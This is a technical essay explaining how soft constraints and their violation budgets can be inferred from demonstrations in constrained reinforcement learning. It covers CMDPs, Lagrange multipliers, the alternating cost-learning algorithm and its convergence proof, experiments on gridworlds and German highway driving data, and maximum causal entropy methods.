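# Inferring soft constraints and their violation budgets from demonstrations

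## Constraints, budgets and the problem of inferring them

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the limits under which an agent acted from records of its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies a reward, a number scoring each step, and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much of it as possible. For many tasks a reward is not enough. A driver merging onto a highway wants to reach a destination but also needs to keep a gap to the car ahead, and the right gap depends on speed, traffic and weather. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) use this example in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* to show why engineers struggle to specify such limits by hand. It may be easier to record competent drivers and infer the limit from the recordings.

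*Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (Gaurav, 2025) gives a reason to treat a safe following distance as a constraint rather than subtract reward for tailgating. A penalty large enough to keep an agent out of an unsafe state in one environment may be too small in another, where larger rewards outweigh it, whereas a constraint against entering the state transfers unchanged.

Much of the early work looked for absolute prohibitions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), on which several later methods build, requires demonstrations that never violate the constraints being inferred, and leaves occasional violations to future work. Real demonstrators rarely meet that requirement. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) point out that an agent in a partly random environment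 can seldom eliminate the chance of a violation. They turned to limits that hold only on average. Inferring such a limit requires learning both what counts as a cost and how much of it the demonstrator tolerates.

### Decision processes, costs and budgets

The standard model of a sequential task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state from a given state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In Gaurav's example, a delivery truck can go from its warehouse to company A, B or C and earn 5, 3 or 1. It then spends 1 on fuel to reach a second warehouse, where it stays. Company A is the best choice, with a total reward of 4.

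A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The discounted return of a trajectory is

Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ),

so a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its face value. Since both the policy and the environment may be random, the agent maximizes the expected return.

For theoretical work a different description of the same behavior is more convenient. The occupancy measure, μ(s, a), is the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair:

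μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected return, multiplied by the same factor, is then the sum of μ(s, a) r(s, a) over all state-action pairs. Dividing μ(s, a) by the total share of state s recovers the policy in every state the agent visits.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost function c(s, a), which gives each state and action a number that counts against a limit, and a budget b, which is the limit. The agent's problem becomes

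maximize Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), subject to Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b,

where μ ranges over the occupancy measures that some policy can actually produce. Both sums are linear in μ. With finitely many states and actions this is a linear program, and standard solvers handle it in polynomial time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work in this form because the same problem, written in terms of π, is in general not convex.

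Here b is an average cost per step. Many papers leave out the factor 1 − γ and limit the discounted total cost instead, which makes the same budget 1/(1 − γ) times larger. With γ = 0.99, for example, a budget of 0.75 per step becomes a total of 75. Various papers also write the budget as α, β, ε or d.

### Three units at most, or three on average

In an example from Gaurav and colleagues, a truck has a weight limit of 200 kg that no trip may exceed. The trip to company A would involve a weight of 300 kg, the trip to B 200 kg and the trip to C 100 kg, so the truck has to settle for B. Other limits are looser. Gaurav and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rule to use no more than 3 units of energy. As a hard constraint, the rule applies to every trajectory. As a soft constraint, it applies to the average over trajectories, so some may exceed 3 units.

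Suppose three trips use 1, 4 and 4 units. The average is 3, so the soft constraint holds, although two of the trips violate the hard one. A probabilistic constraint instead limits the probability that a trip's total exceeds 3. If these trips are typical, that probability is two thirds, which is within a limit of 70% but not a limit of 10%. If the last trip used 40 units instead of 4, the share of trips over the threshold would stay the same, but the average would rise to 15.

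When costs are never negative, a hard constraint is a budget of zero, since non-negative numbers can average zero only if they are all zero (strictly, all but a set of trajectories with probability zero). A limit such as "never use more than 3 units of energy" can also be written as a budget of zero. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this kind of limit as a separate formulation, in which the total cost must stay under a threshold with probability one. The conversion adds the energy used so far to the state, charges a cost of 1 at the step where the total passes 3, and sets the budget on that new cost to zero.

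*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares hard and average limits in a simple example. An agent can go left any number of times, collecting 1 unit of reward and 1 unit of damage each time, or go right and finish. Under a hard limit of 5 units of damage, it goes left five times and then right. Under an average limit of 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both agents earn 5 on average, but the second does no damage in one episode out of six and more than 5 units in about a third of episodes, since (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33. This spread is a drawback for anyone deploying the agent, and it also means that a single bad episode is no evidence that the agent has no limit.

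A limit on the average can guarantee a limit on the probability, but it also rules out some policies that meet the probability limit. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues trace through earlier work in control theory. Holding the expected number to 0.05 therefore keeps the probability at or below 5%. A policy that enters an unsafe state on one trip in 25 and stays for ten steps also meets the 5% limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.4. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats the two formulations as related but not equivalent. The average version remains among the most popular, according to Wachi and colleagues, largely because a cost that adds up step by step can be handled with methods already developed for rewards.

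### What an observer has to infer

In the forward problem, the agent has r, c and b and looks for a policy, while in the inverse problem an observer has r and a set of demonstrations and looks for c and b. A candidate c and b explain the demonstrations if an agent that solves the CMDP with them and r behaves as the demonstrator did. Gaurav and colleagues define the task in nearly the same way, but simplify it by fixing b beforehand and learning only c, on the grounds that multiplying both by the same number leaves the constraint unchanged.

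Constraints are easier to infer when the observer knows the reward. In the truck example, the observer sees the truck drive to company B. If the payments of 5, 3 and 1 are public, the observer can tell that the truck passed up 2 units of reward, so something must have ruled out company A. If the payments are secret, B may simply pay best, and the observer has no reason to infer a constraint. Gaurav and colleagues take the reward as given because it is otherwise hard to tell whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximizing a reward, or doing both. Liu and colleagues describe this assumption as a simplification that the whole field makes for identifiability, meaning that unlimited data would determine a unique answer. Knowing the reward helps, but different constraints can still produce the same behavior.

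In some fields, it is natural to assume that the reward is known. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) defends this assumption for robotics, where the reward is often just the shortest path or the shortest time to a goal. It also requires that the known reward not already include a penalty for breaking the unknown constraint.

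Constraints are harder to infer from people's behavior. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) calls a fully known reward often unrealistic for anything beyond basic highway driving. City drivers share speed limits and lane boundaries but have different preferences. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who take a longer route for the scenery. Its method sorts unlabeled trajectories into groups, learns a reward for each group, and looks for prohibitions that all the groups share. It was tested on a six-by-six grid with 20 trajectories, half from an agent that prefers grass and half from one that prefers rocks. The method found the forbidden water cells, but it also marked as forbidden several harmless cells that neither agent had visited.

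That result came from a setting with only forbidden states, where there is no budget to estimate. New work still usually assumes a known reward. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, do so in their main setting and cover the unknown-reward case in an appendix, and their demonstrators never break the constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse problem, in which the costs and the budget are known and the reward is unknown.

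### Two meanings of "soft constraint"

These papers use "soft constraint" in two different senses. Gaurav and colleagues use it to mean a limit on average cost. Liu and colleagues and *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) use it in the same sense, calling a constraint hard if its budget is zero and soft if its budget is above zero.

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) defines a soft constraint differently, as a penalty subtracted from the reward whenever the agent does the unwanted thing. In its grid experiments, reaching the goal adds 10 to the reward, a straight step subtracts 4, and entering a constrained cell subtracts 50. The total penalty has no cap. If a detour would lose more reward than entering the cell, the agent will enter it, and will do so again whenever it faces the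 same choice. Gaurav and colleagues state explicitly that constraints of this type are not the soft constraints of CMDPs.

In robotics, *TARC* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2025) uses the labels the other way round. It trains robots to consult their control policy less often. In one version, each query carries a fixed penalty, which *TARC* calls the soft constraint. In the other, the expected number of queries has a limit, and the training procedure adjusts the penalty until the robot meets it. *TARC* calls this constraint hard, but it is soft by Gaurav's definition because single runs may exceed the limit.

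It is safest to classify a model by what it holds fixed, whatever its label. Here, "soft constraint" always means a limit on average cost with b above zero, and a model with a fixed penalty and no limit is a penalty model. The two can produce identical behavior in a single task, so they can be confused even when the terms are clear.

### The price of a budget in a two-action example

The budget's Lagrange multiplier, λ, links a limit on cost to a penalty for it. It is the reward the agent would gain per extra unit of allowed cost. An example adapted from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour has one state and two actions. The first action has reward 0 and cost 0, the second has reward 2 and cost 1, and the budget is 0.75.

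An agent interested only in reward would take the second action every time if it had no limit. Human demonstrators are less consistent, so most inverse methods assume that the agent also gets a bonus for randomness. This bonus is the entropy of its policy, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), multiplied by a temperature. The agent almost always picks the best action when the temperature is near zero and chooses almost at random when it is very high. The bonus also makes the best policy unique, which makes it easier to reason backwards from behavior. Let the temperature be 1.

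Write p for the probability of the second action. With only one state, the occupancy measure and the policy are the same thing, so the expected reward is 2p, the expected cost is p, and the agent maximizes

2p − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Without the limit, this expression reaches its maximum where its slope, 2 − ln(p / (1 − p)), is zero. The odds p / (1 − p) must then equal e², or about 7.39, so the agent takes the second action with probability p = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88.

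With a budget of 0.75, an average cost of 0.88 is too high. The expression rises until its single peak at p = 0.88, so the agent's best choice within the budget is p = 0.75. The average cost then meets the budget, even though each use of the second action still costs 1.

The price is the slope at the point where the agent had to stop. At p = 0.75 the odds are 3, and

λ = 2 − ln 3 ≈ 2 − 1.10 = 0.90.

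The two terms show what one more unit of allowed cost would do. It would add 2 units of reward, but using it would make the agent more predictable and so lose ln 3 units of entropy bonus. Raising b from 0.75 to 0.76 confirms the figure, because the maximum rises from about 2.062 to 2.071, a gain of roughly 0.009 for 0.01 of extra budget.

Replacing the limit with a penalty of 0.90 for each use of the second action produces the same behavior. That action then has a value of 2 − 0.90 = 1.10, which is ln 3 to two decimals. An agent with this entropy bonus chooses between two actions with odds equal to e raised to the difference in their values, so the odds are 3 to 1 and p is again 0.75. Without the entropy bonus, the penalty would be 2. Both actions would then have a value of zero, and the agent would have no reason to prefer 75% to any other figure.

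In this example the constraint is active because the agent uses the whole budget and would gain from a larger one. If b had been 0.95, the constraint would have been slack. The agent would have stayed at 88%, as it would under any budget above that level, and the Lagrange multiplier would have been zero.

An observer who knows the rewards and the temperature, and sees the agent choose the second action three times out of four, can run the calculation in reverse. Odds of 3 to 1 imply that the second action was worth ln 3, or about 1.10, more than the first to this agent. The difference in rewards is 2, so something reduced the second action's advantage by about 0.90. The observer cannot determine from the count alone whether that was a limit or a fixed penalty.

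## Learning a cost function by alternating between policy and constraint

Gaurav and colleagues infer a soft constraint by repeatedly correcting a guessed cost function. An agent first learns to collect the known reward under the current guess. If it then behaves differently from the demonstrator, called the expert in this literature, the guess was wrong. The algorithm raises the cost of what the agent did, while keeping the expert's average cost within the budget, and the agent learns again under the new cost function. The method is adapted from inverse reinforcement learning, which alternates between training a policy and adjusting a guessed reward, but it adjusts only the cost function.

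### The two steps

J(π, r) is the expected discounted total reward of a policy π, J(π, c) is its expected discounted total cost, and π_E is the expert's policy. The budget b limits the total cost. The algorithm keeps an initially empty set Π of all the policies it has found so far.

The policy step solves the ordinary constrained problem for the current cost function,

maximize J(π, r) over π, subject to J(π, c) ≤ b,

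and adds the solution to Π. The constraint step then looks for a new cost function:

maximize over c the smallest J(π, c) among the policies in Π, subject to J(π_E, c) ≤ b.

The smallest cost matters because it belongs to the policy in Π that comes closest to being allowed. If that cost exceeds b, the new cost function rules out every policy in Π, and the next policy step has to find a new one.

A courier chooses one of three routes each day. A street past a school gives a reward of 2, the ring road 1 and a back road 0. The courier's rule is to use the school street on at most half of all days, so the true costs of the three routes are 1, 0 and 0, and the budget is 0.5. An observer sees the courier split the days evenly between the school street and the ring road, for an average reward of 1.5.

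If the algorithm starts with a cost of zero everywhere, the first policy step returns a policy that takes the school street every day. The constraint step then makes that policy's cost as high as possible while keeping the expert's average cost, half the cost of the school street plus half the cost of the ring road, at or below 0.5. With non-negative costs, it does this by assigning 1 to the school street and 0 to the ring road. The second policy step then splits evenly between the two roads, as the courier does.

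The back road's cost did not affect the calculation, because neither the courier nor the agent used that road. At the current pay, the agent would behave the same whether the algorithm set this cost to 0 or 1. But suppose the back road starts to pay 3. Under the true costs, an agent should take it every day and earn 3. If the learned cost is 1, the agent takes the back road on only half the days and the ring road on the other half, and earns 2.

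### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the alternation ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert's. They assume that the reward is never negative, that there are finitely many policies, and that no other policy has exactly the expert's expected return.

Because there are finitely many policies, the algorithm must stop, at the latest when it has added them all to Π. The rest of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the algorithm has stopped without finding the expert's policy, and let V be the value of the last constraint step, meaning the highest minimum cost that any permitted cost function can impose on Π. The last policy in Π satisfies the budget under the last cost function, so the smallest cost in Π, and therefore V, is at most b.

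On the other hand, one particular cost function makes every policy in Π cost more than b. It is proportional to the reward:

ĉ(s, a) = b · r(s, a) / J(π_E, r).

Under ĉ, a policy's total cost is b times the ratio of its return to the expert's return. The expert's cost is therefore b, so the constraint step may choose ĉ. Every policy in Π has a return at least as high as the expert's, because the expert's policy satisfied the budget at each policy step and the algorithm chose a different policy. By the third assumption, each of these returns is strictly higher than the expert's, so each policy's cost under ĉ is above b. V is then both at most b and above b, a contradiction.

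The learned cost ĉ forbids any policy that collects more reward than the expert did, whatever the expert's reason for not collecting more. The proof never uses the fact that the expert was obeying a constraint, so it would work equally well for a demonstrator who was lazy or mistaken about which route yields the most reward. Gaurav and colleagues likewise expect that, given suboptimal demonstrations, their method would find some other constraint under which those demonstrations are optimal. The theorem therefore guarantees that the method reproduces the expert's behavior in the task where the demonstrations took place, but not that the learned cost is the true one.

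The key step also needs a budget above zero, because with b = 0, ĉ is zero everywhere and rules nothing out. This matters in the courier example, where a constraint with a zero budget can ban the school street or permit it, but cannot distinguish using it on half the days from using it daily.

Each of the three assumptions deserves some caution. Gaurav and colleagues argue that negative rewards are not a problem because adding a positive constant to the reward of every step leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. That is true if all episodes have the same length or never end, but if episodes can end early, the constant favors policies that take longer. They justify assuming a finite number of policies by noting that a computer stores a policy's parameters with limited precision. That number is still so large that the theorem gives no useful estimate of how many rounds the algorithm needs.

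Uniqueness is the most demanding assumption, and the courier example violates it. Taking the school street on three days out of four and the back road on the fourth also earns 1.5 on average. The two policies are equally good and equally permissible under ĉ, but the second uses the school street 50% more often than the true rule allows, so an agent can match the expert's return and still break the expert's constraint.

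In the thesis, Gaurav restates the theorem without the uniqueness assumption. The new proof treats two policies as equivalent when their returns are equal. The theorem still concludes that such policies generate the same trajectories, which equal returns do not imply. (Gaurav says the proof makes three assumptions but lists only two.) The proof also assumes that the last policy found has the lowest return in Π. This can fail, because a new cost function only has to exclude the policies already found and may permit a higher-return policy that an earlier cost function excluded. The 2022 version, which makes a stronger assumption, is safer to rely on.

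### Replacing the worst case by an average

The constraint step is hard to carry out as written. The expert's policy is unknown, so its cost has to be estimated by averaging over recorded trajectories. The set Π keeps growing, and maximizing a minimum over it is difficult. Also, c has no upper bound, so if every policy found so far visits a place where the expert never goes, the cost of that place can grow without limit. Gaurav and colleagues prevent this by representing the cost as a small neural network whose output always lies between 0 and 1.

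For the growing set, they replace the minimum with an average. The constraint step now maximizes J(π_mix, c), where π_mix is a weighted mixture of the policies in Π, while keeping the expert's cost at or below b. This is much easier to optimize, but the theorem no longer applies. Suppose the budget is 1 and Π holds two policies. One candidate cost function gives them costs of 10 and 0.2, and another gives each a cost of 2. The first function has the higher average, 5.1 against 2, but it leaves the second policy within the budget, so the next policy step may return to that policy. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that they lose the guarantee and report that the algorithm still converged in their experiments.

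A different kind of guarantee holds for averages. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) treats the alternation as a game between a policy player and a constraint player. In each round, the constraint player picks the cost function that maximizes the separation between the average of all past policies and the expert, minus a regularizer that keeps the choice from swinging wildly between rounds. The policy player's limit is the expert's cost under the current cost function, so nobody has to supply b in advance.

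Kim and colleagues prove that, for at least one of the cost functions produced along the way, an agent trained under it earns at least as much reward as the expert, and its true cost exceeds the expert's by no more than an error that shrinks with the number of rounds. The proof requires the set of candidate cost functions to contain the true cost and to be convex, meaning that any blend of two candidates is also a candidate. Neural networks of a fixed size do not generally satisfy this. But the result does not require a unique return, and its guarantee is more useful to someone who wants a safe agent because it bounds the true cost directly. Like Gaurav and colleagues' theorem, it does not guarantee recovery of the cost function. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery a poor goal for a single task, because two cost functions may differ only in states the expert never visits.

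Later work uses the same alternation to learn other kinds of constraints. *ILCL* (2025) describes a method that learns rules about the order and timing of events, written as logical formulas. In each round, the method searches for the formula that most penalizes all earlier policies relative to the expert, then trains a new policy to satisfy that formula.

### Why the Lagrangian version oscillated

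Both steps are constrained optimizations, and the usual way to solve such problems is with a Lagrange multiplier. For the constraint step, this means finding

min over η ≥ 0 of max over c of J(π_mix, c) − η (J(π_E, c) − b).

Here η is the multiplier on the expert's budget during learning, as distinct from λ, the multiplier on an agent's budget. The algorithm alternates between a small step to improve c and a small step to adjust η. When the expert's cost exceeds b, η rises and pushes the cost function down. η is still high when the expert's cost returns to within the budget, so the cost function keeps falling. η then decreases gradually, and once it is low enough, the cost function rises until the expert's cost exceeds b again.

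Gaurav and colleagues observed this cycle in a seven-by-seven gridworld. The multiplier swung up and down during training, and the share of expert trajectories that satisfied the learned constraint started high and then fell. The learned cost function was noisy but still recognizable, and they accept that the approach is correct in principle. The plot of the multiplier comes from one training run in one environment, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

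Their alternative is a penalty method, which Liu and colleagues trace to an existing framework called Deep Constraint Correction. It uses the function ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The constraint step becomes

minimize over c: −J(π_mix, c) + w · ReLU(J(π_E, c) − b),

with a weight w that a person sets in advance. While the expert is within the budget, the second term vanishes and all costs that the mixture incurs go up. Once the expert exceeds the budget, the second term pulls costs back down wherever the expert goes. Since w never changes, there is no lagging multiplier to set off a cycle.

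The drawback is having to choose w. Gaurav and colleagues tried 1.5, 15 and 150, found 1.5 too small, and settled on 15. The formula gives a possible reason. When the expert is over the budget, raising the cost of a state-action pair still lowers the total loss if the mixture visits that pair more than w times as often as the expert does. At w = 1.5 many pairs may meet this condition, far more than at w = 15, and their costs keep rising even though the expert is already over the budget.

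The policy step uses the same idea but sets w to zero and alternates between two kinds of update. One adjusts the policy until its average cost is within the budget. The other is an ordinary update from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves reward and ignores cost, so the budget holds only approximately. In the thesis, Gaurav explains that with a larger w the agent tended to settle for the first acceptable behavior it found instead of finding better ones.

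The case against multipliers is weaker for the policy step than for the constraint step. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does report that results in the policy step depended on the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, so an agent could fail to match the expert even when the learned constraint was correct. But Gaurav and colleagues themselves used a Lagrangian version of PPO for simulated robots and for one of the two driving datasets, because a highly optimized implementation was available.

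### Giving less weight to behavior that resembles the expert's

The practical algorithm has one more component, which addresses a problem that arises as the agent improves. The agent's trajectories overlap more with the expert's, and the constraint step pushes up the cost of the shared states because the agent visits them. Whenever the expert is over the budget, the step also pushes down the cost of those states because the expert visits them. The two effects partly cancel, which slows learning.

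To reduce the overlap, Gaurav and colleagues train a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns how probable each state-action pair is in the expert's data. They score each pair by its negative log probability and count it as unlike the expert's if its score is more than one standard deviation above the mean score of the expert's pairs. A trajectory's weight is the share of its pairs that are unlike the expert's. A policy's weight in the mixture is the average weight of its trajectories.

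They then removed these parts one at a time on four tasks. In two gridworlds, A and B, an agent must reach a goal without crossing a block of costly cells. In two versions of CartPole, an agent must balance a pole on a moving cart while keeping to certain positions or directions. Without the mixture or the weights, the constraint step used only the latest policy, and learning diverged on gridworld A and was prone to cycling. With the mixture but equal weights, learning converged more slowly on gridworld B and on one CartPole task. On the other CartPole task, all versions did about equally well. So most of the improvement comes from the mixture, and Gaurav and colleagues describe the benefit of the weights as minor.

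The weights are risky for soft constraints because they depend on where the agent goes but not how often. In the courier example, the school street and the ring road are equally common in the expert's data, so neither counts as unlike the expert. An agent that takes the school street every day therefore gets a weight of zero, even though overusing that street breaks the budget. The weighting works better when demonstrators avoid costly states altogether than when they enter them in moderation.

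The gridworlds hardly test this case, because a visit to a costly cell has a cost of 1 and Gaurav and colleagues chose a budget of 0.99 to disallow such visits. CartPole is a better test, because the cart may start in a costly position and has to incur some cost before it can leave.

### Slippery gridworlds

Gaurav and colleagues tested their method in a stochastic version of gridworld A, where the agent moves, with some probability, in a random direction instead of the one it chose. They trained five times at each setting and measured the mean squared error between the learned and true costs across cells. They also measured how far the agent's distribution of visits was from the expert's.

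| Slip probability | Error in the cost function | Distance from expert's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.29 |

The true cost of each cell is either 0 or 1 and the grid has 49 cells, so a cost function that is completely wrong on four cells and right on the rest has an error of 0.08. An error of 0.02 corresponds to one wrong cell.

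A small slip probability improved the learned cost. Gaurav and colleagues explain that slips take the agent to cells it would otherwise never have visited, so the algorithm learns about those cells too. With a slip probability of 0.5, the demonstrations become noisy and the advantage disappears, though the error is no worse than without slipping.

The match with the expert's behavior, by contrast, got worse at every step. Between slip probabilities of 0 and 0.3, the error in the cost function fell by more than half while the distance from the expert's behavior tripled. Gaurav and colleagues attribute part of this growing distance to the policy step, which performs less well in a more random environment. The cost function improved even though the theorem guarantees only matching behavior.

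Cost errors need careful interpretation. Gaurav notes that scaling up the cost and budget together gives an equivalent constraint but can make the error arbitrarily large. The measure also counts all cells equally, including those no sensible agent would enter.

### Following distances and lane changes on German highways

The two driving experiments use recordings of real traffic, for which the true constraint is unknown. The first uses HighD, a dataset of German highway traffic recorded by drones. Gaurav and colleagues took about 100 trajectories from one stretch of road. The simulated car has to reach the far end without hitting the vehicles ahead, and the cost function depends on its speed and its center-to-center distance from the car in front.

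The learned cost rises when the gap is too short for the speed. At 20 meters per second (72 km/h), the boundary between low and high cost is at roughly 60 to 80 meters. Close to 40 meters per second (144 km/h), it is at 125 to 150 meters. Both correspond to a time gap of about three to four seconds. Two other methods, an imitation learner and a hard-constraint learner, gave similar gaps at the lower speed but 160 to 180 meters at the higher one. They also assigned a high cost to more of the situations the recorded drivers had been in, and to some very large gaps, which is hard to justify as a safety rule.

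A distance that grows with speed is a plausible result, and the alternating method fits these drivers best of the three. The exact number of seconds is less informative, because the algorithm draws its boundary between where the recorded drivers went and where the simulated agent went. Drivers with an open road ahead keep long gaps without meaning to, so the boundary may well sit at a longer gap than the shortest they would have tolerated.

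The second experiment uses ExiD, a similar dataset from highway sections with many lane changes. Gaurav and colleagues selected about 1,000 lane changes with no other vehicles nearby. The state is the sideways distance to the center of the target lane, and the action is the sideways speed. The learned cost function assigns a high cost to moving away from the target lane. At 10 meters from the lane, the car has to move toward it at 1 meter per second or more, while at 2.5 meters any sideways speed is acceptable.

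Gaurav and colleagues point out that this agrees with common sense, and neither of the other two methods produced a reasonable cost function. However, the result is weak evidence that the method can discover a hidden rule, because an agent whose task is to reach the target lane has little reason to move away from it, with or without a constraint.

In the thesis, Gaurav makes a larger claim for this experiment, presenting the result as a constraint that changes with traffic from moment to moment. The state now includes the distances to the cars ahead and behind, and whether another vehicle overlaps sideways. The evidence for the claim is thin, because the lane changes still take place with no other vehicles around and the published plot holds the traffic features at fixed values. An appendix lists only the distance to the lane and the sideways speed as inputs to the cost function. The error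 figures for the gridworlds, CartPole and the robots are the same as in the original paper.

### Running times

Each round requires training an agent from scratch, so Gaurav and colleagues expected their method to be slower than the other two, but it was sometimes faster. The table gives their average training times over five runs. Ant and HalfCheetah are simulated walking robots.

| Task | Rounds | Alternating method | Imitation learner | Hard-constraint learner |
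|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld A | 10 | 1 h 16 min | 7 h 15 min | 10 h 43 min |
| Gridworld B | 10 | 1 h 20 min | 7 h 13 min | 10 h 37 min |
| CartPole (move right) | 10 | 9 h 43 min | 7 h 39 min | 15 h 56 min |
| CartPole (middle) | 10 | 7 h 40 min | 8 h 0 min | 16 h 0 min |
| HighD | 3 | 5 h 9 min | 1 h 47 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Ant | 5 | 6 h 25 min | 2 h 8 min | 6 h 48 min |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 9 h 32 min | 2 h 32 min | 7 h 28 min |
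| ExiD | 5 | 2 h 22 min | 1 h 52 min | 32 h 20 min |

The methods used different implementations of the policy step, and the load on the machines varied, so small differences in running time mean little. The number of rounds matters more. If one policy step takes time t and one constraint step takes time t′, n rounds take about n(t + t′). Ten rounds were enough in all of these tasks, far fewer than the theorem's worst case of trying every policy.

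## Maximum causal entropy methods

Gaurav and colleagues' theorem concerns a demonstrator who solves the budgeted problem exactly. Maximum causal entropy methods assume a less consistent demonstrator who picks better actions more often but not always. An observer can then search for the cost function that makes the demonstrations most probable. The search is fairly simple because, under this assumption, an agent with a budget behaves exactly like an agent that loses a fixed amount of reward for each unit of cost. This equivalence also removes the budget from the calculation.

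### Counting choices but not luck

Causal entropy measures only the randomness in the agent's own choices. It is the discounted sum, over the steps of a trajectory, of the entropy of the action given the current state. The older maximum entropy model applies to whole trajectories and makes each one's probability proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its total reward.

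The two models agree when the environment is deterministic, but not when outcomes are random. Suppose a driver can take a main road worth 1 for certain, or a shortcut worth 4 or −4 with equal probability, for an average of 0. At a temperature of 1, the causal model favors the main road by odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. The older model gives the main road a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.7 and the shortcut a weight of ½e⁴ + ½e⁻⁴ ≈ 27.3, so it predicts the shortcut about ten times as often as the main road. An observer who fits the older model to a driver with causal odds would have to infer a nonexistent constraint, a penalty of about 3.3 on the shortcut, to explain why the driver favors the main road.

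Liu and colleagues list two maximum causal entropy methods for random environments. The method by McPherson and colleagues (2021) handles only discrete states and actions. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that also handles continuous ones.

### Deriving the policy

With a temperature T, the agent's problem is

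maximize Σ μ(s, a) [r(s, a) − T ln π(a|s)], subject to Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b.

The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a charge of λ per unit of cost above b:

L(π, λ) = Σ μ(s, a) [r(s, a) − λc(s, a) − T ln π(a|s)] + λb.

For a given λ, the last term is a constant, so the agent's best policy is the one it would choose with no limit and a reward of r − λc. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and V(s) the value of being in state s. Then

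Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′),

V(s) = T ln Σ exp(Q(s, a) / T),

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / T),

where the first sum runs over next states s′ and the second over actions.

The last two lines come from a small optimization in each state. The agent chooses probabilities that add up to 1 and maximize Σ π(a|s) [Q(s, a) − T ln π(a|s)]. Setting the derivatives to zero under this constraint shows that Q(s, a) − T ln π(a|s) must be the same number for every action. Solving for π(a|s) and making the probabilities add up to 1 shows that this number is V(s), which is also the maximum of the sum.

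These are the soft Bellman equations. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a), and the soft version approaches this maximum as T goes to zero. Since Q includes the value of later states, a cost several steps ahead makes the actions that lead to it less likely.

The multiplier λ is chosen to minimize the maximum of L over policies. The slope of this maximum with respect to λ is b minus the agent's expected cost, so an algorithm should raise λ when the expected cost exceeds b and lower it when the expected cost is less than b, while keeping λ non-negative. The updates stop when the expected cost equals b, or at λ = 0 if the constraint is slack.

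In the two-action example, with temperature 1 and λ = 0.90, V = ln(1 + 3) ≈ 1.39, leaving out future value, which is the same for both actions. The second action then has probability exp(1.10 − 1.39) ≈ 0.75, as before. Adding λb ≈ 0.68 to V gives about 2.06, the maximum of the original constrained problem.

### When a budget and a price give the same behavior

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove (Proposition 3.4) that, for some λ ≥ 0, the budgeted problem has the same solution as the unconstrained problem with reward r − λc. With several constraints, each has its own λ.

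The proposition requires a strictly convex regularization and Slater's condition. A regularization is a term like the entropy bonus. Strict convexity means that a blend of two different behaviors always scores better on this term than the average of their separate scores, so two different behaviors can't both be optimal. For entropy, Slater's condition amounts to requiring that some policy stays within the budget while giving every state-action pair a positive share of time.

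The proof has two steps. First, with the right Lagrange multiplier, the solution of the budgeted problem also maximizes the Lagrangian over all policies, including those that exceed the budget. This follows from standard duality theory and holds without entropy regularization. Second, strict convexity of the regularizer guarantees that the Lagrangian has only one maximizer, so an agent that maximizes it must choose the solution of the budgeted problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also had to show that a regularizer that is strictly convex in the policy is strictly convex in the occupancy measure, which earlier work had doubted.

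Slater's condition excludes hard constraints. When costs are never negative and b = 0, a policy that tries every action exceeds the budget if any action has a positive cost. In the two-action example, the Lagrange multiplier is 2 at a budget of 0.5, 4.2 at 0.1, 6.6 at 0.01 and 8.9 at 0.001. It grows without limit as the budget approaches zero, so no finite multiplier can enforce an absolute prohibition, although a large one comes close.

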